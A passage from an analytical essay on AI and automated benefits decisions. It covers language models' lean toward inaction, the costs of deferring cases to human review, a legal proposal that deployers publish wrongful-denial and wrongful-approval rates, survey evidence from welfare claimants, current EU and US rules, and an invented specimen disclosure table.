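| GPT-4o | 6% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |

Most of the 13 models leaned toward inaction, but three leaned toward action. The percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary use because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which moral theories disagree. Among the five models they added to the main test, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, the average rate of inaction in both versions was 17% on the selected dilemmas and 7.5% on a random sample. Several newer models have come out since.

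Simple prompts changed the models' lean toward inaction. Asking the eight models in the main test to think step by step cut inaction in both versions from 30% to 14% on average and raised action in both versions from 6% to 14%. This removed the average lean, but the wording still determined the answer in more than a quarter of cases. Asking the models to argue against their first answer raised inaction to 40%.

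Other findings point to the same instability. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reported that GPT-4o advised diverting a runaway trolley to save more people in 41.5% of 1,000 attempts, while o1-mini, another OpenAI model, did so in 99.2%.

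None of these studies tested eligibility decisions, and it isn't obvious whether the same tendencies would lead to more denials or more approvals there. Doing nothing leaves a new applicant without a benefit but lets a current recipient's home care continue, so a model biased toward inaction could be harsh toward applicants and lenient toward current recipients. A model biased toward answering "no" would deny more people when the question is "Should we approve this claim?" and fewer when it is "Should we reject this claim?"

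An agency could measure both effects cheaply by running the same few hundred old files through the model with each wording. If the answer changed for 8 in every 100 people, their outcomes would depend on the wording alone. Lee and colleagues could not separate a tendency to favor inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because inaction always meant answering "no" in their test. An agency would do better to vary the question and the starting position independently.

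### What to do when nobody has stated the costs

Suppose a model estimates that an absent applicant has a 25% chance of being eligible, and nobody has given it a cost ratio. It could ask for the ratio, pass the case to a person, take whichever action is easier to reverse, or decide without the ratio.

Asking works well for a missing ratio because the ratio is a policy question, and one answer from the agency applies to every later case. The answer doesn't have to be exact. If officials say only that the ratio is between 2 and 10 to 1, the range used in the first section, the model can already approve an applicant with a 50% chance of being eligible and deny one with a 5% chance. The exact ratio matters only for applicants between 9% and 33%. A missing fact about the applicant is harder to get, because the official using the model may not have it and the applicant isn't there to supply it.

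Passing a case to a person sounds safe, but the delay has a cost. Let C_WA and C_WD again be the costs of a wrongful approval and a wrongful denial, and q the probability that the applicant is eligible. Let H be the cost of a human review, and d the harm to an eligible applicant from waiting, as a share of the harm from a wrongful denial. If the reviewer always gets it right, deferring costs

q × d × C_WD + H,

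compared with (1 − q) × C_WA for approving and q × C_WD for denying. The table uses a cost ratio of 4 to 1 and a review that costs a tenth as much as a wrongful approval.

| Harm from waiting, as a share of the harm from denial | Chance of eligibility at which deferring is best |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% to 64% |
| 50% | 5% to 30% |
| 80% | 13% to 21% |
| 90% | Never |

A model can choose sensibly between deferring to a reviewer and deciding itself only if it has been told how long the queue is. If a reviewer will answer the same afternoon, it should defer often. If the queue lasts for months, it should almost always decide, and with this ratio it should approve anyone above 20%.

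By default, models may defer far too often. In the medical tests by Yamin and colleagues, the models could diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer, and in some settings they deferred almost every case. Adding a probability to the prompt made them more decisive, even when that probability was the model's own earlier estimate and added no new information about the patient.

The strongest objection to constantly deferring cases to staff is that the delay leads to people being denied. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses *Holmes v. Knodell*, a lawsuit over SNAP in Missouri, where the state refused applicants for not obtaining an interview, whether or not they qualified. The judge noted that nearly half of the state's denials were procedural. In Los Angeles, the share was about 30% in 2018–2019. AI did not cause those denials, but software that sends more cases to the same staff could easily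 add to them.

Error rates can also miss the harm caused by delay. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible. A model decides 600 cases correctly and defers the other 400, which include 300 eligible people. Half of those 300 give up waiting. The model made no errors in the cases it decided, yet 150 of the 800 eligible applicants (19%) received nothing. An agency that reports a model's error rates should therefore also report how many cases the model deferred, how long those cases took, and how many people dropped out.

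Taking the reversible action avoids the queue, but which action is reversible depends on the decision. A patient can leave an emergency department after a false alarm, while a missed heart attack may be fatal. A chatbot can later answer a question it refused, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon. Benefits decisions are harder to classify. An agency that starts payments late can add what it owes, but that won't undo an eviction. It can recover money paid by mistake only by putting a poor family in debt.

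For a benefits agency, the most defensible arrangement is probably to state a range of cost ratios in advance, let the model decide the cases where every ratio in the range gives the same answer, and send the rest to a person who must decide by a deadline. If the deadline passes, the agency could provisionally approve the application, so that applicants aren't denied because it is short of staff. A filter for dangerous requests should instead refuse any request that hasn't been reviewed by the deadline.

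## A proposal to make deployers publish and justify their balance of errors

Michigan has not disclosed how often its SNAP software flags cases with nothing wrong, and UnitedHealth's critics have had to guess nH Predict's error rate from a few appeals. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a rule that would cover both. Anyone who deploys software to make important decisions about people would have to publish how often the software wrongly denies and how often it wrongly approves. If the balance looked wrong, the deployer would have to justify it or reveal more about how the system works.

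### Deciders as agents of the public

Cofone and Strandburg, both law professors, start from what economists call a principal-agent problem. An agent acts for someone else, the principal, but has interests of its own and knows more about the work than the principal does. A homeowner who can't tell whether a roofer did a good job has this problem.

Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and a benefits agency as its agent, because the law delegates power to the agency. They extend the idea to private employers, landlords, schools and lenders, since discrimination and consumer protection laws give these organizations duties to the public too. The extension is debatable, as a bank's shareholders would say the bank works for them, and Cofone and Strandburg don't try to settle how far such duties should go. But the case for publishing error rates depends only on the weaker claim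 that the public has a legitimate interest in how banks treat applicants.

An agent can put its own interests first when it designs or buys a system. It may spend too little on accuracy, or concentrate on avoiding the errors it expects to be blamed for. It can then refuse to disclose the result. Automation leaves these temptations in place because it only moves the choices from the caseworker to whoever designs or buys the software.

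Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive if it benefits the person and true if it is correct from society's point of view, so a false negative is always a wrongful denial and a false positive is always a wrongful approval. They treat the error profile as a clue to whose interests a system serves. If a system rarely approves wrongly but often denies wrongly, society may prefer that balance. Or the deployer may be serving itself, because supervisors notice only wrongful approvals or because each approval creates work. An agency may also approve too readily for selfish reasons, such as to avoid complaints.

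A deployer should also publish how it pays its vendor, because the payment terms can show a financial interest without anyone having to infer it from the errors. The WISeR companies' payment formula, for example, shows that they earn money from denials.

### What each kind of error profile would trigger

Cofone and Strandburg propose sorting systems by their two error rates. Experts and politicians would set the cutoffs for each type of decision.

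| Error profile | What it suggests | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| High quality: both rates low for every group | Probably no self-serving design | Little need for oversight, and the best case for commercial secrecy |
| Low quality: both rates high | Neglect, unless a cheap first screen makes sense | Extensive disclosure in most cases |
| Moderate quality, balanced | A fair compromise or too little investment | Checks, especially if the people affected have little power |
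| Moderate quality, lopsided | A choice that may serve the decider | Justification, then more disclosure if it fails |
| Moderate quality, different between groups | Bias or neglect of one group | Justification, then more disclosure, even at the cost of some cheating |

A lopsided or unequal profile creates a rebuttable presumption, meaning a regulator or court assumes a problem until the deployer shows otherwise. The deployer could answer that one error does more harm or costs more to prevent. Cofone and Strandburg think denying food stamps to a family in need is almost certainly worse than giving them to a family that doesn't need them, so they would accept more wrongful approvals there.

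If the explanation fails, the deployer discloses more in stages. It might start with the system's objective, the sources of its training data and how it was tested, and go on to edited code. It could give the most sensitive details only to an auditor, an expert agency or a court.

Group differences matter most when an average hides them. A system that is 90% accurate overall could be 97% accurate for one group and 65% for another that makes up about a fifth of cases. Groups with similar accuracy can still suffer different kinds of error, as happened with COMPAS. Cofone and Strandburg's other example is software that predicts child abuse. Agencies hold more data on poor families, so the software may wrongly flag more of them while missing abuse in richer homes.

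A regulator should look at error counts before excusing a "high-quality" system from scrutiny, because low error rates can still mean many mistakes. The imaginary content filter wrongly flagged only 1% of permitted posts, yet more than half of its removals were wrong.

### Why error rates give little away

Deployers often say that disclosure would help people cheat. Cofone and Strandburg answer that a disclosure seriously helps cheats only under four conditions:

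1. the system relies on an imperfect stand-in for what it is meant to measure;
2. the disclosure concerns something that people can change;
3. changing it is cheap enough to be worthwhile;
4. the change improves the person's result without making them more deserving.

An overall error rate does not meet the second condition. An ineligible applicant who learns that an agency wrongly approves 15% of people like them still doesn't know what to write on the form to get approved.

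Systems that are easy to cheat also tend to be inaccurate even before anyone cheats. Suppose a charity wants to hire people committed to community service. If it asks for only ten hours of volunteering, applicants can easily fake commitment, and many uncommitted people will have done ten hours anyway. If it asks for ten hours a week over five years, few people would do that just to get the job. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest watching for inconsistency. If a deployer tolerates many wrongful approvals but refuses disclosure because cheating would add more, it probably has another reason for refusing.

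Cofone and Strandburg go a little too far in saying that error profiles pose no risk of helping people cheat. If an agency published that it wrongly approves 40% of ineligible applicants who report self-employment, dishonest applicants would know to report self-employment. The agency could publish error rates by age or sex and give only an auditor the breakdowns by things that applicants can easily change or misreport. Cofone and Strandburg recommend this kind of split for other details that would help people cheat.

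Deployers' other common objection is that disclosure exposes trade secrets. The usual case for secrecy is that companies won't invest in better software if rivals can copy it, but an error rate shows how well a system works without showing how to build it. The case is also weaker when a government commissions the software, because the contract pays for development. Vendors with bad figures would lose sales, but that is not a good reason to hide the figures. Publishing them may encourage investment. Buyers can struggle to judge decision software even after using it, so without published rates, a company that spends money on accuracy may lose to a cheaper one that doesn't.

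### Random errors need not be balanced

The presumption against lopsided profiles depends on a premise that Cofone and Strandburg state without proof: "If errors occur randomly, we expect the error profile to be symmetric." This is true in a special case. If a faulty computer reversed 5% of otherwise correct decisions at random, both error rates would be 5%. Even then, the numbers of wrongful denials and wrongful approvals could differ, as they did for system B in the first section.

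Random mistakes in the evidence can also make the two error rates differ. Suppose a benefit has an income limit of $2,000 a month and 4,000 people apply. Of the 3,000 eligible applicants, 600 earn $1,900. Of the 1,000 ineligible applicants, 100 earn $2,100. Everyone else is far from the limit. If the software reads 20% of incomes as $200 too high and another 20% as $200 too low, it will wrongly deny 120 people (4% of those eligible) and wrongly approve 20 (2% of those ineligible). The rates differ even though nobody favored either error, because a larger share of the eligible applicants earn close to the limit.

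The threshold also affects the balance, and the best threshold depends on both the base rate and the cost ratio. Suppose a system gives each applicant a score. The scores of undeserving and deserving applicants follow bell curves of the same width, centered on 0 and 2 and measured in standard deviations. If b is the share of applicants who deserve approval and k the cost ratio, the cutoff that does the least total harm is

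x = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − b) / (b × k)].

The wrongful-denial rate is the area under the deserving curve to the left of x, and the wrongful-approval rate is the area under the undeserving curve to the right of x.

| Share who deserve approval | Cost ratio | Wrongful-denial rate | Wrongful-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 1 | 38% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 80% | 1 to 1 | 4.5% | 38% |
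| 20% | 4 to 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 50% | 4 to 1 | 4.5% | 38% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 0.9% | 65% |

All six rows describe the same software, with the threshold set as well as possible. The 38% wrongful-denial rate in the first row comes from treating the two errors as equally bad when few applicants qualify, though it could be mistaken for contempt for applicants. The second and fourth rows have identical, balanced error profiles, but the cost ratio is 1 to 1 in the second and 4 to 1 in the fourth, and nobody could tell them apart without knowing the base rate.

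A balanced profile can also be unjustified. Suppose 80% of 10,000 applicants are deserving, and a wrongful denial does four units of harm while a wrongful approval does one. A threshold that held both error rates at 16% would do about 5,400 units of harm, compared with about 1,600 at the best threshold. Because the best threshold has unequal error rates, a regulator that looked only for lopsided profiles would question it and accept the more harmful one.

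How much worse one error is than the other doesn't determine how many of each should occur. Cofone and Strandburg blur this related distinction when they turn Blackstone's maxim into a target of ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. When one error counts as four times as bad as the other, the best threshold in the table produces about 4, 8 or 19 wrongful approvals for each wrongful denial, depending on the base rate.

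A small change to the proposal could answer this criticism. Cofone and Strandburg already say that deciders should justify departures from whatever asymmetry society considers appropriate, and that could become the main test. A deployer would first state its cost ratio and base rate, and a regulator would compare the published error rates with the rates those figures imply. Deployers with balanced error rates would then have to justify them too.

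### When nobody knows the right answer

Calculating an error rate requires knowing which decisions were wrong. Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that deciders usually don't know this, and suggest estimating the rates by reviewing a sample more thoroughly, checking how past cases turned out, or at least using the data used to test the software. They add that a deployer with no error profile for an important system has failed a minimum standard, and that policymakers might ban the system's use. In the meantime, anyone can compare how often the system approves each group.

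Thorough review works well for benefits and medical claims, as the inspector general's re-examination of 250 Medicare Advantage denials showed. Test data are riskier because the answers they treat as correct are often old decisions. If caseworkers wrongly denied 10% of eligible applicants and new software copies their decisions perfectly, its wrongful-denial rate will appear to be zero.

Banning systems without an error profile would be too strict for bail. Courts cannot count needless detentions, and banning the risk score would leave the decision to judges whose own errors are equally hidden. A court could still publish how released defendants behaved, the possible range of outcomes had the others been released, and any difference between cases decided with and without the score. Approval rates by group are easier to get but less informative, since one group may contain a larger share of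 people who qualify.

Deployers can also manipulate the figures they publish. An agency could press applicants with doubtful cases to withdraw before it has to decide, or choose easy cases for review. An outside office should therefore select the cases for review, and the agency should report withdrawals next to its error rates.

### The burden of reporting

In 2024, Martin and colleagues objected to rules that impose one set of duties on nearly every use of AI in benefits offices. They were responding to a White House draft that would have required an impact assessment, public consultation and, where practicable, a way to opt out whenever AI meaningfully influenced a decision about benefits. They feared that a tool that merely reads scanned forms would face the same duties as one that refuses claims, although the Postal Service has used software to read text since 1965. Delay also harms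 applicants. Before the pandemic, 97% of unemployment payments were on time, but the figure fell below 60% when applications surged.

This is a good argument against making every small tool go through a long approval process. It is a weaker argument against publishing error rates, because Martin and colleagues want agencies to check random samples of AI output, and those checks supply most of the data needed. If re-deciding a case takes an hour, a sample of 1,200 cases takes less time than one employee works in a year, which a large agency can manage.

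Measuring the office's final decisions would also avoid arguments about which tools count as AI. A form reader that mistakes a 1 for a 7 can cause a wrongful denial, and that error would show up in the office's rates whether or not the software was classed as AI. The same duty should apply to offices that use no AI. Otherwise an agency whose caseworkers make many mistakes could avoid scrutiny by keeping its old system.

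Small programs will find it harder to estimate their error rates precisely. Suppose a county checks 30 eligible applicants and finds that it wrongly denied 3. Its measured wrongful denial rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Even if it had found no errors, the true rate could be 9%. Comparisons between groups are even less reliable. If a regulator makes ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant.

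Counties that use the same software could pool their samples, and a very small program could combine samples from several years. Regulators should demand an explanation only when the whole confidence interval is outside the acceptable range. Some bad programs would go unchallenged for a while, but a looser rule would accuse good ones by chance.

### Who should choose the cost ratio

A system that makes yes-or-no decisions from probabilities already has a threshold, which implies a relative weight for wrongful denials and wrongful approvals. Critics can fairly say that choosing this weight is political and that a technical report should not settle it. Publishing the weight lets people object to it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that deciders should not normally make such choices alone, because they have reason to keep their own costs down.

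One option is to ask the public. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the US and UK about using AI to decide welfare applications. In two of its three studies, participants rated whether they preferred public servants or an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people, on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third, participants chose between pairs of AI programs.

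| Study | Participants | Usual wait | Extra wrongful rejections accepted for a decision one week sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | 987 | 8 weeks | 2.4 percentage points |
| UK, 2022 | 1,462 | 4 weeks | 5 percentage points |
| US, 2024 | 800 | 40 working days | About 0.75 percentage points |

The last figure is converted from a study whose participants accepted a 0.2% higher chance of wrongful rejection for each 1% cut in waiting time. The usual rejection rate in the study was 30%, and a working week is 12.5% of 40 days, so participants accepted an increase of 12.5 × 0.2% × 30%, or 0.75 percentage points, for a wait one week shorter. Some participants in the first two studies may have read a percentage "more false rejections than public servants" as a relative increase, so the three figures are only roughly comparable.

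The harm of deferring cases to a human reviewer depends on how bad waiting is compared with a wrongful denial. Taken literally, the answers imply that a ten-week wait does anywhere from 8% to 50% as much harm as a wrongful denial, which is too wide a range to set policy by.

Welfare claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide. The average gap was 5.9 points on the 100-point scale in the first US study and 5.7 in the UK. In the third study, claimants gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did but weighed errors similarly. Telling UK participants that people could appeal to a public servant did not significantly change their preferences.

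These gaps are modest, but a poll of the whole population would mostly hide them. Claimants made up about a fifth of the representative US sample, so the overall average was only about 1 point below the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points above the claimants' average.

When researchers asked non-claimants to answer as a claimant would, they also overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the UK participants earned a small bonus for accurate guesses. Knowing a claimant or having claimed another benefit did not noticeably improve their guesses. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the US but by a statistically insignificant 0.9 in the UK.

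The UK result is the strongest because Dong and colleagues registered that prediction in advance. They noted in an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), that they had not registered the first US study. The third study's results are less clear-cut. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and errors, but claimants also clearly underestimated how much non-claimants cared about errors.

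None of the studies measures how many wrongful approvals people would accept to prevent one wrongful denial. Participants learned how many more eligible people the AI would reject, but not how many ineligible people it would approve, so their answers compare wrongful denials only with waiting. Dong and colleagues suggest that future research examine other types of error.

A legislature could commission that survey, report claimants' answers separately, and then set a range of acceptable ratios. Claimants shouldn't necessarily decide the range, because taxpayers bear much of the cost of wrongful approvals. But officials will probably misjudge what claimants want if they rely on their own sense of it.

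### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to report errors. Its high-risk category includes AI used to decide on public benefits, credit and hiring. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. It doesn't specify which metrics, so the providers of systems A and B from the first section could each declare 95% accuracy, although B wrongly denies four times as many eligible people. Article 13 adds performance for specific groups "when appropriate", but it doesn't separate wrongful denials from wrongful approvals either.

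These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as benefits and hiring until December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2, 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave Brussels more time. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she might not welcome another reporting duty.

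The delay leaves time for a technical standard on accuracy to require reporting of both error rates, without any change to the law. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows official European technical standards, and by October 2026 only one of those for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

Other rules ask for different things.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it give both error rates? |
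|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy and whichever metrics the provider used | Only if the provider chooses them |
| EU Digital Services Act | Accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation | The wrongful-approval rate, but not the wrongful-denial rate |
| US SNAP audits | A payment error rate and a case and procedural error rate | No, though they cover payments and denials separately |
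| US Medicare Advantage disclosures | Percentages of requests denied and of appeals overturned | No |
| US fair credit laws | Some disclosure to applicants of why a lender refused them | No |

None of these rules requires a deployer to state a cost rator justify its balance of errors. US hiring and housing laws require less disclosure than the credit laws. Cofone and Strandburg note that they forbid decision-makers to rely on characteristics such as ethnicity or disability but don't require them to disclose their criteria.

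### A specimen disclosure

The table shows what an agency might publish under an amended version of the proposal. The agency and all its figures are invented, and the ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Decisions in one year | 20,000: 15,000 approvals and 5,000 denials |
| Applications without a decision | A further 1,100 people withdrew, and the error rates exclude them |
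| How the agency established the truth | Outside caseworkers re-decided 600 random approvals and 600 random denials without seeing the first decision, and phoned applicants when a file was unclear |
| What the reviewers found | 30 of the 600 approvals and 72 of the 600 denials were wrong |
| Wrongful-denial rate | 4.0%, or about 600 of 14,850 eligible applicants (range 3.2% to 4.9%) |
| Wrongful-approval rate | 14.6%, or about 750 of 5,150 ineligible applicants (range 10% to 19%) |
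| Share of denials that are wrong | 12% (range 9% to 15%) |
| Approval threshold | 20% estimated chance of being eligible |
| Calibration check | Of reviewed applicants with scores from 15% to 25%, 21% were eligible |
| Cost ratio and reason | 4 to 1, within a range of 2 to 10 that the legislature set after surveying claimants |
| Wrongful-denial rate by age | Under 65: 2.5%, or 275 of 11,000 (range 1.7% to 3.3%). 65 and over: 8.4%, or 325 of 3,850 (range 6% to 11%) |
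| Wrongful-approval rate by age | Under 65: 13%, or 475 of 3,650 (range 8% to 18%). 65 and over: 18%, or 275 of 1,500 (range 10% to 27%) |
| Appeals | 800 people appealed and the agency reversed 240 denials, after a median of 41 days |
| Vendor's payment | A flat annual fee, whatever the software decides |

The agency estimates its totals by applying the error rates in its samples to all its decisions. If 12% of 5,000 denials were wrong, it wrongly denied about 600 people. If 5% of 15,000 approvals were wrong, it correctly approved 14,250 people. Adding the 600 wrongly denied gives 14,850 eligible applicants. Appeals corrected at most 240 of the 600 wrongful denials, or 40%.

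The system is 93% accurate, and its overall lean toward approval fits the stated cost ratio. But eligible people aged 65 and over are more than three times as likely as younger eligible people to be wrongly denied, and the ranges for the two groups don't overlap. Under Cofone and Strandburg's presumption, the agency would have to explain the difference. It might answer that older applicants have trouble uploading documents. The regulator could then ask how many of the 325 wrongful denials involved a missing document, and what it would cost to phone people before denying them.
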